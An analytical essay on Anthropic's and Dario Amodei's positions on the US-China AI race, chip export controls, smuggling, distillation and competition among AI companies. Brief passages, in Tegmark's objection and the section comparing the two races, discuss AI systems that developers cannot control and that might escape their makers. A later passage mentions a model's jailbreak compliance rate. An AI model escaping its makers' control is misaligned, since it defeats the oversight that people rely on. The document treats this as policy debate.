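# Anthropic and Dario Amodei on the AI race with China and the race among AI companies

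## Two races and Anthropic's first position on each, 2021 to 2024

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. By the end of 2024, he had taken public positions on two AI races. He wants the United States and its allies to win the race with China, and he wants the US government to help them win by keeping the most advanced chips from China. He has said that it does not matter who wins the race among AI companies, provided they compete over the right things, and he wants a company that takes safety seriously to influence the others to do the same. The two positions call for opposite treatment of rivals, and Anthropic has a stake in both races.

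Amodei worked at Google Brain and then at OpenAI, where he was vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other people from OpenAI, including his sister Daniela, who leads the company with him. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in March 2025, he said that the group had come to expect the technology to have enormous consequences and did not feel that OpenAI's leadership was serious enough about building it well. Daniela Amodei described the departure more gently in a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), saying that the founders were running towards something more than away from something.

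Their sense of the stakes came from scaling laws, which several of them worked out around 2019. If developers give a fairly simple learning algorithm more data and more compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips), the resulting model gets better at cognitive tasks across the board, by a predictable amount. The group saw this pattern in models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and bet that it would hold at a billion dollars and beyond. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) attributed the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 mostly to a 250-fold increase in compute. The company guessed that the largest training runs would grow another 1,000-fold in five years, and many of its staff felt this would be enough for human-level performance at most tasks.

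If compute matters this much, few organisations can keep up. A frontier company is one that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day, and according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), international rules would need to cover five to ten of them. The chip supply chain is narrower still. When Michael Froman, the Council on Foreign Relations' president, asked in the 2025 interview what could halt AI progress, Amodei put an interruption to the chip supply first. His example was a military conflict over the small disputed territory that produces the chips, evidently Taiwan. US export controls exploit this narrowness by restricting the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A country subject to the controls can still train AI models, but it has to use older, fewer or smuggled chips.

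### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for competing with other AI companies starts from the belief that very capable AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the AI transition to take centuries rather than years or decades, but that it had to prepare for the outcomes it anticipated. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, Amodei wrote that the basic development of the technology seemed inevitable because powerful market forces drive it. He used the word "inevitable" again in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a later essay on AI's dangers.

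Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, one more well-funded laboratory could bring it a year or two sooner, and safety researchers might badly want that time. The argument from inevitability therefore has to assume that Anthropic's entry brings the date forward very little, or at least that its safety work is worth more than the time lost. Anthropic recognized this problem, writing in 2023 that it must make every effort to keep safety research from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology, and that it generally did not publish its work on raw capabilities. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research. Amodei later put the delay at roughly six months, and told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company had not been sure it wanted to be the one to start a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race began without Anthropic. This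 supports the assumption, though it is a single product launch from a time when Anthropic was small.

Anthropic gave several reasons for working at the frontier rather than leaving safety research to a university or non-profit. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and the changes are sometimes abrupt. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety techniques work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself against a written list of principles. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only evidence from large models is likely to convince anyone. Renting access to another company's model would not be enough, since researchers need a model in-house to look inside it or retrain it. These reasons depend on the premise that no outside body could get close enough to the leading systems to do the work.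 In Anthropic's *Building Anthropic*, a filmed conversation among the co-founders from December 2024, one of them recalls not knowing whether more AI labs were good for the world, and arguing for a long time for a non-profit that would only do safety research.

The argument so far justifies a careful laboratory but does not address careless ones, which *Core views* barely mentions. Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the document, that it did not discuss the incentives that would push the founders, funders and staff to accelerate, or explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work.

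In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei described a "race to the top", in which a company sets an example that pushes others to do the right thing. Fortune (2025), reporting his views, described the opposite, a race to the bottom, as competition to release products as fast as possible regardless of the risks. His main example of a race to the top was interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Anthropic paid for a team to work on it for three or four years with no commercial return, and published the results. The work attracted recruits, and Amodei asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies soon had interpretability teams too. Anthropic lost its advantage and had to find another good practice to lead on, which in Amodei's telling is how the race keeps moving upwards.

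In their conversation, the co-founders described other sources of pressure. If a company shows that it can do well on safety and stay competitive, regulators, prospective employees and even some customers will expect the same of other companies. The more money the company makes, the more its rivals will want to copy whatever made it successful. One founder compared this to a carmaker that fits seat belts and is glad to see them copied. The co-founders argued that a company that refused to build the technology would not have this influence, because it would not have proved that anyone can build it safely and still compete.

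Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, a commentary of May 2026, says the whole thesis rests on this pull on rivals, and that seems right. The claim assumes, first, that outsiders can tell careful companies from companies that only look careful. Amodei said that some rivals took up interpretability because they did not want to seem irresponsible, and a rival with that motive may copy only the visible part. The claim also assumes that safety does little harm to a company's competitive position. An interpretability team is cheap beside a training run, but a rule that might one day forbid a company to release its best model could do it much more competitive harm, so rivals have the least incentive to copy such a rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules tying safeguards to the capability of its models, is of this type. Amodei said in 2025 that other companies had followed within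 a few months of its publication, though how much of the substance they adopted has to be judged from the later record. He did not rely on example alone, and on the Lex Fridman Podcast he listed narrowly drawn regulation among the things that would align the industry's incentives.

### The entente

In 2023, Anthropic's *Core views* addressed both races in one sentence, warning that rapid progress may set off competitive races that lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy AI systems. It does not suggest that nations should enter the race and try to win. Nineteen months later, in the peace and governance section of *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed a way to win the race among nations.

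In that essay, the race is to build what he calls powerful AI, a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could come as early as 2026. He was confident that it would cure diseases but not at all confident that it would favour democracy. He wrote that AI could help either side in a conflict and, if anything, seemed likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, the main tools of an autocrat. He recalled that American policymakers had once expected trade to liberalise China, which it did not. He concluded that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI appeared, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries.

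Amodei offered his "current guess" at how to get it, under the name of an entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would

- secure the supply chain for powerful AI and scale up quickly;
- block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and semiconductor equipment;
- use the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to achieve "robust military superiority", which he calls the stick;
- offer the benefits of powerful AI, the carrot, to a widening circle of countries that agree to support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy.

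He likened the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. In a footnote he credited the strategy's name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation, and said the paper laid out roughly the same strategy.

Amodei reasons that as more countries take the offer, those outside become more isolated and face an opponent they cannot beat. At some point, even the worst adversaries would be better off giving up competition with the democracies in return for the benefits and avoiding a fight they would lose. If it all worked, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won. Amodei called this very difficult, and said it would take close cooperation between companies and governments and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about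 how to balance pressure and incentives.

The bargain looks less attractive to an autocracy. A few lines later, Amodei hopes that democracies will use their better AI to send uncensored information into autocracies through channels the regimes cannot block. He imagines dissidents carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, one of the activists who helped bring down the Milošević government in Serbia. A ruling party that read the section would learn that the coalition offering it medicine and growth also hoped to see it fall, and it might well prefer to keep competing, even from behind. Amodei also says little about how a temporary lead would become permanent. He writes only that democracies "may be able to parlay" their superiority into something durable. In another footnote, he expects AI's contribution to building better AI to have a smaller effect than people imagine, which gives little reason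 to expect a permanent lead.

### Tegmark's objection

The best-known reply came the same month from Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The Hopium Wars*, he took "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argued that if the West adopts the entente strategy, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will cut corners on safety. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark called this one a suicide race because both sides lose massively if either finishes.

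His conclusion depends on his view that developers will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it or give it lasting goals. Most work called alignment, he wrote, trains models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He thought the first AGI would probably be a language model combined with memory, tools and other programs, and that research on controlling such hybrids was primitive. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He said a company that claimed to have a plan but kept it from competitors would be lying, because even a company that loses the race is better off if the winner's system stays under control.

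Tegmark proposed that countries keep developing "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that serve specific goals, under safety standards like those for drugs and aircraft. They would hold off on AGI until its developers could give quantitative safety guarantees, as jet engine makers do. He thought the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest, because neither government wants its own companies to build something that might overthrow it. They would then have reason to harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

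Anthropic's co-founders described AI safety as a very hard but solvable problem. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he supported talks with China but was not especially optimistic about them, because two sides racing for a technology worth perhaps more than everything else combined were unlikely to slow down much. In that case, an American pause would leave AI development to a government that had not paused. He thought limited cooperation might be possible on the risk of AI systems acting against human interests, similar to cooperation on nuclear safety, and that more might become possible if strong evidence showed the danger was imminent.

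Tegmark and Amodei disagree most about whether people will be able to control powerful AI by the time they build it. Tegmark writes that Amodei and others who favour the entente agree with him that smarter-than-human machines could take over, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control". If Tegmark is right, a Chinese refusal to stop makes the situation more dangerous but gives the United States no reason to finish first. If Amodei is right, it matters a great deal what kind of government finishes first, and waiting is also risky. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was about the odds. He guessed that Amodei put the chance of permanent authoritarianism well above the chance of losing control, while most people who worry about AI risk do the reverse.

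The entente strategy requires more confidence about controlling AI than Anthropic expressed in 2023. Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well, and it declined to bet on how hard the problem would prove. It described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and the company's task is to sound the alarm so that the world's institutions can prevent dangerous AIs from being developed. Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in that scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. *Machines of Loving Grace* deliberately describes what happens if everything goes right, and its passage on the entente does not mention the control problem. A coalition that scales quickly is a reasonable plan in the optimistic scenario but a terrible one in the pessimistic scenario, and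 Amodei did not explain in the essay how the coalition would find out which it was in. Tegmark gave little evidence that Beijing would regulate AGI as he hoped.

### Two ways to treat a rival

Amodei's arguments for the race to the top and for the entente both assume that someone will build powerful AI regardless. Tegmark has since described a camp within AI safety that holds that superintelligence is inevitable and that its own in-group had therefore better build it. In the race to the top, Anthropic publishes its interpretability research and its safety policy so that OpenAI and Google can use them, and Amodei counts it as a success when they do. Under the entente, the coalition tries to make its adversaries fall behind by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from them. A company joins the race to the top by catching up with Anthropic on safety, but a country can share in the benefits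 of the entente only by supporting the coalition's strategy or, if it is an adversary, by giving up the competition.

The clearest reason Amodei has given for the difference is the law. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that among companies in the United States and allied democracies, "you can imagine passing laws that create some restraint". No comparable law governs two rival states. The milder pressures in the race to the top are presumably also weaker on Chinese laboratories, which have little to fear from American regulators and do not compete with Anthropic for most of their staff.

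Amodei also treats the two races differently on whether it matters who wins. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he said that it does not matter which company wins a race to the bottom, "because we all lose", or a race to the top, because all of them will have adopted good practices. He thinks it matters enormously which state wins. He said in 2025 that whoever establishes dominance in AI will have military and economic dominance everywhere, and he finds AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". But his remark about the race to the bottom is very close to what Tegmark had said a month earlier about the United States and China. If haste can produce an AI system that escapes its makers, it can do so in a national programme as well as in a company. Amodei's reasons for treating China differently, which concern who would hold the power and who could enforce restraint, do not make a hurried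 system any easier to control.

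## The case for chip export controls, January 2025 to December 2026

Amodei has argued for keeping advanced chips from China more persistently than for any other part of the entente strategy. In January 2025, he and Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, wrote in an op-ed that China's best AI chips, Huawei's Ascend series, were much less capable than Nvidia's, and that Huawei might not be able to make enough of them even for China. Their argument looked weaker within weeks, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which came close to the best American models at reasoning. DeepSeek reported having trained the underlying model, V3, for about $6 million, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing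 its engineers to do more with less. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the same month.

### Why DeepSeek's costs did not surprise him

Amodei started from the scaling laws. As an illustration, he said that a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models for less. An improvement that makes training twice as efficient lets them build the 40% model for $5 million. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms made training about 1.68 times cheaper each year, and by 2025 he guessed that the overall rate was about four times a year. Smarter models are so valuable to companies that they use these savings to train better ones, and spend as much as before or more.

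Companies also change what they scale up from time to time. From 2020 to 2023 it was mainly pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of internet text. In 2024 they began adding a second stage that uses reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before it answers. They were spending so little on this stage that an increase from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. OpenAI released a model trained this way in September 2024, and Amodei thought any company with a strong pretrained model could now cheaply produce a similar one, as DeepSeek had with R1. He expected this to change quickly as every company spent more.

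Amodei thought V3 was the real innovation, but its training cost was about what he would have predicted. If costs fall fourfold a year, matching a year-old American model should cost a quarter of what that model did. Amodei put V3 about a factor of two behind those models on the scaling curve, which means it needed only half the compute of a model that matched them. A V3 that cost an eighth as much as they did would therefore be exactly on trend. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those models, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If it cost $30 million, DeepSeek's $6 million was a fivefold saving, less than the trend predicted.

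The $6 million also left out most of DeepSeek's spending. Allen explained in written testimony to the House science committee that it covered the final, successful pretraining run, at an assumed $2 per hour for each chip, and none of the hundreds of experiments before it. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, worth about $1 billion. He guessed that the major American AI companies had two or three times as many. If those numbers are right, DeepSeek was a well-equipped competitor, and its success showed little about what a company can do without chips.

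### Why millions of chips matter

If companies put all the savings from cheaper training into smarter models, a large stock of chips becomes more valuable. Amodei expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He thought several American companies would certainly have the chips, and that only well-enforced export controls could stop China from getting them too.

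If China gets its millions of chips, the world is "bipolar", and both the United States and China have powerful AI. Amodei doubted that the balance would last, because China could put more talent, money and attention into military uses and has a larger industrial base. If China doesn't get the chips, the world is "unipolar", at least for a time, and only the United States and its allies have such models. They might then make their temporary lead durable, because AI systems can help build better ones. The case for the controls relied quite heavily on this effect, though three months earlier, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei had expected it to be smaller than people imagine.

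In a footnote, Amodei limited the aim to keeping China and other authoritarian countries from "gaining military dominance", and wrote that everyone should benefit from AI in science, medicine and quality of life. This is more generous than the entente, which offered those benefits in return for support. But he did not explain how to separate military uses from beneficial ones. A data centre that can run millions of copies of a model for drug research can also run them for weapons research, so a rule that denies China the chips denies it both uses, though others could still share the medicines they develop.

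In an online discussion, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader raised another objection, that China could steal the first powerful models almost immediately. The same reader conceded that China would probably still lack the chips to run enough copies to compete, which is the best defence of Amodei's position.

Amodei argued that smuggling, the obvious weakness in export controls, could not grow large enough to matter. He said smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade, but $10 billion would be hard to hide and $100 billion harder, and a million chips are physically difficult to move. DeepSeek's chips seemed to support him. The company reportedly had a mix of H100s, which the United States had always banned from export to China, H800s, which Nvidia could sell there until October 2023, and H20s, which it could still sell there. Amodei reasoned that DeepSeek would have bought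 only H100s if smuggling were easy.

Amodei seems to have underestimated chip smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, or about a third of all China's AI compute. The figure combines two estimates, one based on indictments and press reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and the other on the number and size of sellers inside China. The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected, and the paper's assumption that about a quarter comes to light is an educated guess. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, a Fortune commentary by Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues (2026), values the restricted Nvidia chips that reached China at $10 billion, the amount Amodei had thought would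 be hard to hide.

### Lobbying while the rules changed

Since October 2022, American companies had needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials refused applications by default. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Framework, which limited sales to many other countries so that chips would not reach China through them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) put the cap at roughly 50,000 H100s per country between 2025 and 2027. H20s did not count towards the cap. Amodei wanted the H20 banned as well because it is good at running finished models, though less efficient for training them.

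Anthropic made the same requests to the government. In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, it asked for controls on the H20, and in April it backed the diffusion framework while asking for tighter thresholds and more money for enforcement. As evidence of smuggling, it cited chips hidden in a fake pregnancy bump and chips packed with live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling tall tales and said that American firms should concentrate on innovating. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that any chips had been diverted, but Quartz noted that a Commerce Department under secretary had contradicted him.

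Over the rest of 2025 the Trump administration tightened the rules and then loosened them. It required licences for the H20 in April, withdrew the diffusion framework in May, and lifted the H20 restriction in July. China then restricted H20 imports. In December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese buyers. The Commerce Department replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review, and the government arranged to take 25% of the revenue.

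Anthropic already refused to serve China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries it does not serve. It reasoned that Chinese law can compel Chinese-owned companies to share data or help the intelligence services wherever they operate, and that these companies could use Claude to improve Chinese military systems or rival models.

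In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei wrote that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, and that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and speeding up work on its successors. He argued that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that someone would very likely build powerful AI in those years. Selling China chips or chipmaking tools would therefore, in his view, give away the advantage when it mattered most. He compared the claim that America wins by spreading its technology to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing made the casings. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

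### The 2028 paper and the summer disputes

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) set out the company's policy at greater length on 14 May. The Decoder noted that it came out during a visit by Trump to China. The paper describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States closes the remaining loopholes, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. In the other, China stays a few months behind and makes up the difference by adopting AI faster and selling it cheaply abroad.

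By then Anthropic had to explain why Chinese models were still so close if compute was decisive. It credited Chinese talent but mainly blamed workarounds. Besides smuggling, Chinese companies rented banned chips in other countries. The Financial Times had reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models on such chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal because the controls covered chip sales, not remote use. Chinese companies also relied on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. Anthropic said Chinese labs opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and it called this industrial espionage. It asked the government to close the rental loophole, make such distillation clearly illegal, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and promote American AI abroad.

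In July Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones and could have been 12 to 18 months ahead without distillation (Seth and Chow, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He said that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts involved in distillation each week. Critics replied that distillation is a standard technique in AI development. They also thought Anthropic was in a poor position to object because it had paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over pirated books.

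A dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, followed in the same month. Chinese companies lead this part of the market. Huang organised a letter urging Washington not to restrict such models, which Google and OpenAI signed. Anthropic was the only frontier company to decline. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, Amodei responded that Anthropic had never called for a ban. He described less capable open models as "a public good" and thought that forbidding American companies to use Chinese ones would do little to stop hostile governments. He still wanted tighter controls on the chips used for the most powerful models. This is consistent with the 2025 essay, in which he said that DeepSeek's researchers were not his adversaries and directed his argument at the government they answer to.

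In November 2026, the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence to use controlled chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. American policy still permits some chip sales to China that Amodei wants to stop. The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales drew new criticism in November 2026, after The New York Times exposed failures in the government's vetting of buyers. The Speaker of the House supports a bill to tighten controls on hardware exports, but Congress had not passed it by early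 December 2026.

### The forecast against late 2026

Amodei's predictions about chips have held up better than his expectations about models.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite photographs of the rooftop cooling equipment to work out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's estimated chip sales. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. China is short of good chips, but not of buildings or electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, counted over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity of all kinds in China, against 56 in the United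 States.

The US lead over China is smaller in national totals than in a comparison of single sites. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one. It may grow, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

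Even so, if 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the country had about two million by the end of 2025. That would mean China as a whole has already reached the "millions of chips" that Amodei hoped to deny it. He evidently meant millions for each leading company, since he expected several American companies to have them. By that measure, China is still well short. But he never said how concentrated the chips had to be, and the choice he described between a bipolar and a unipolar world depends on it.

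The gap between American and Chinese models has barely changed. In January 2025 Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older. Chhabra put the gap at six to nine months in July 2026, and Dan Wang gave the same range that November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Everlyn and colleagues go further and place China at the frontier of the model race.

If the cost of a given capability falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, it takes about 17 months to fall sevenfold and 19 months to fall ninefold. A country with a seventh or a ninth of the compute should then trail by about a year and a half. This calculation is crude, because it treats a country's whole stock of chips as if it went into one training run, and because some of the fourfold gain comes from better hardware. But the result is near the top of Chhabra's estimate for a world without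 distillation. The actual lead is shorter, which could be the result of distillation and rented chips, as Anthropic says. It could equally be because following is easier than leading, or because Chinese engineers are unusually good at saving compute. If either of those is the main reason, closing the loopholes will produce a lead much shorter than 12 to 24 months.

According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run some popular models for users and are starting to power training runs. But answering users' questions demands less of a chip than training a frontier model, and Anthropic's May paper cites American officials and press reports saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips.

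### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which then arms itself. Beijing has good reason to see the controls as a threat. Amodei wrote that he wanted to stop China from gaining military dominance, but three months earlier he had proposed that the democracies acquire "robust military superiority" for themselves, and in the unipolar world he described, they would have a commanding and lasting lead. A Chinese official who read this would probably conclude that China needed its own chips and its own powerful AI as soon as possible.

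In a February 2025 interview for ChinaTalk, Jordan Schneider asked Amodei how he had come to favour export controls after warning for years about racing. Amodei answered that the two positions "aren't really opposed", because his worry was a race between equals. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic argues that if Chinese labs are level or just behind, companies on both sides will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A large lead would let the United States be careful and give it more influence in safety talks with China. Anthropic added that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and that a DeepSeek model had complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

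This answers the objection only if the leader uses its lead to be careful and the follower does not respond by taking more risks. The comparison of safety practices is little evidence of either. It is also uncertain whether China's government is in the race that Anthropic describes. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and treat AI as a practical tool. Anthropic points to China's military purchases of AI and to Chinese labs trying to build the most advanced models. Both accounts could be accurate, in which case a policy meant to win the race might persuade Beijing to enter it in earnest. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of treating its beliefs about China like religious doctrine and of being unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

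### Self-reliance

Controls may also give China a reason to build the industry it lacks. Hugging Face raises the possibility that the global AI ecosystem will centre on China instead of the United States. Anthropic replies that Beijing started its large chip investment programmes years before the controls, and that China still cannot make advanced memory at scale or buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. China's response in 2025 supports Anthropic's first point. When Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Beijing restricted imports of the chip, so a more open American policy did not ensure that China would keep relying on American chips.

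The Huawei figures suggest that China is still years away from self-reliance in chips. A few years are enough for Amodei's argument, which is about the period before powerful AI arrives. A strong Chinese chip industry in 2035 would matter little if powerful AI comes in 2027, but if powerful AI takes another ten years, the controls will have given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market for most of that time.

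### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to Claude at premium prices, and Chinese companies offer cheaper models that customers can often download and run themselves. Weakening those companies would help Anthropic's business, though Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms so far earn only about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had also given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That was a substantial sum for a company whose sales were running at about $5 billion a year in August 2025, shortly before it introduced the ownership rule. Anthropic has also kept lobbying against Nvidia's sales to China, even though it needs Nvidia's chips and Nvidia agreed in late 2025 to invest in it. A company that cared only about revenue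 would probably have kept the customers and stayed quiet about its supplier. These choices make it likely that Amodei believes what he says about China, though he can believe it and also profit from it. There is more reason for doubt where outsiders cannot check Anthropic's numbers. The main example is Chhabra's estimate that distillation has shortened America's lead by several months, since the account records that might support it belong to Anthropic and its American competitors.

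## Has Anthropic sped up the race among companies? The record to summer 2026

Critics argue that Anthropic, which grew out of worry about AI, has brought dangerous AI closer. They make at least four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Anthropic's models push rivals to release theirs sooner and test them less. To show this, critics need a launch that a rival moved forward because of Anthropic, and preferably some sign of what the rival skipped.
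- Anthropic attracts money and talent to frontier AI. This matters only if the investors and engineers would otherwise have stayed out of it.
- Anthropic's example makes it respectable for people who fear the technology to build it. The best evidence would come from people who joined or invested for that reason.
- Anthropic's warnings about China give American companies an excuse for haste. Here one would look for companies or officials who cite China when they resist limits at home.

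Even if all of this is true, Anthropic could still have done more good than harm, provided it made its rivals more careful as well as faster.

### From the first Claude to Claude 3

Anthropic's decision to hold back the first Claude in 2022 long counted in its favour. *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes "costly signals", which are credible because the sender would lose something by backing down. The full paper counts the delay as one, because Anthropic took a loss it could not recover.

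A Reuters investigation, which Inside Retail carried in June 2026, makes the delay look less effective. OpenAI's staff were already working on an assistant in 2022 and had considered launching it the following March, alongside GPT-4. In mid-November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told his staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later.

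If Reuters' sources are right, OpenAI launched ChatGPT three or four months earlier than it otherwise would have because of a model that Anthropic had not released. OpenAI would probably have launched a chatbot anyway, so Anthropic affected when the boom began more than whether it happened. But rivals evidently react to models they have only heard about, as well as to those on sale. Anthropic could have avoided this only by keeping Claude secret or not building it.

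Some people believed that Anthropic had promised more than a delay. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, was reportedly convinced after talking to Amodei that the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. Another person who talked to Amodei about this in October 2022 understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would sell access only to second-best ones and let someone else go first. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were consistent with this. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which the company itself said advanced the frontier.

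Some employees said that staying behind the frontier was once a priority but never a commitment. Critics have produced no written promise and rely largely on recollections of private conversations. But several people with some influence over the company had the same impression, and Anthropic did not clearly announce that its approach had changed. The most charitable explanation is that Amodei described a plan and his listeners took it for a promise.

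Claude 3 probably did little to hurry OpenAI, whether or not its release broke an understanding. GPT-4 was already a year old, Google had published results for its Gemini Ultra model, and Claude 3 was only slightly ahead. Defenders of the release thought this advance was too small to make OpenAI launch sooner, though they allowed that a much bigger one might. Hurrying matters because a company that brings a launch forward by three months has to cut some of its planned work, and safety testing is one of the easier things to cut.

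By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reacting to each other's moves. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex less than an hour after Anthropic released a new Claude model, according to Tech Brew (2026). Fortune (2026) called these "dueling releases". The timing is weak evidence of acceleration, because models take far longer than an hour to build, and it may show only that both companies wanted the headlines. Reuters' reporting on how the companies reassigned staff and resources is stronger evidence. After Anthropic improved its coding tool, Claude Code, in late 2025, OpenAI moved resources into its own coding product. A year earlier, Amodei had redirected researchers to reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. This evidence suggests that each company speeds up the other. It is much harder to establish what, if anything, either has cut from its safety testing as a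 result.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

In 2025, critics on AI safety forums argued that Anthropic's founders had acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start. The founders had scaled up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then started a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities. The critics thought each step brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing the founders did later could make up for it.

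The GPT models are part of the founders' record, not the company's. But they weaken Anthropic's argument that powerful AI is coming regardless, since some of the people who make that argument did a great deal to bring it about. The critics' verdict also depends on their view that Anthropic had made no safety breakthrough large enough to justify the speed-up, and on their doubt that anyone could ever control artificial general intelligence well enough to be safe. Anyone who shares that doubt should oppose every frontier company, however it behaves.

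One employee, who joined in 2021, replied that many of the factual claims were wrong and that the essay was too one-sided to answer in detail. The employee also disagreed with the critics about whether Anthropic had published important safety research and whether commercial success could be part of a safety strategy. Some of the employee's reasons relied on information that is not public, so outsiders cannot assess them.

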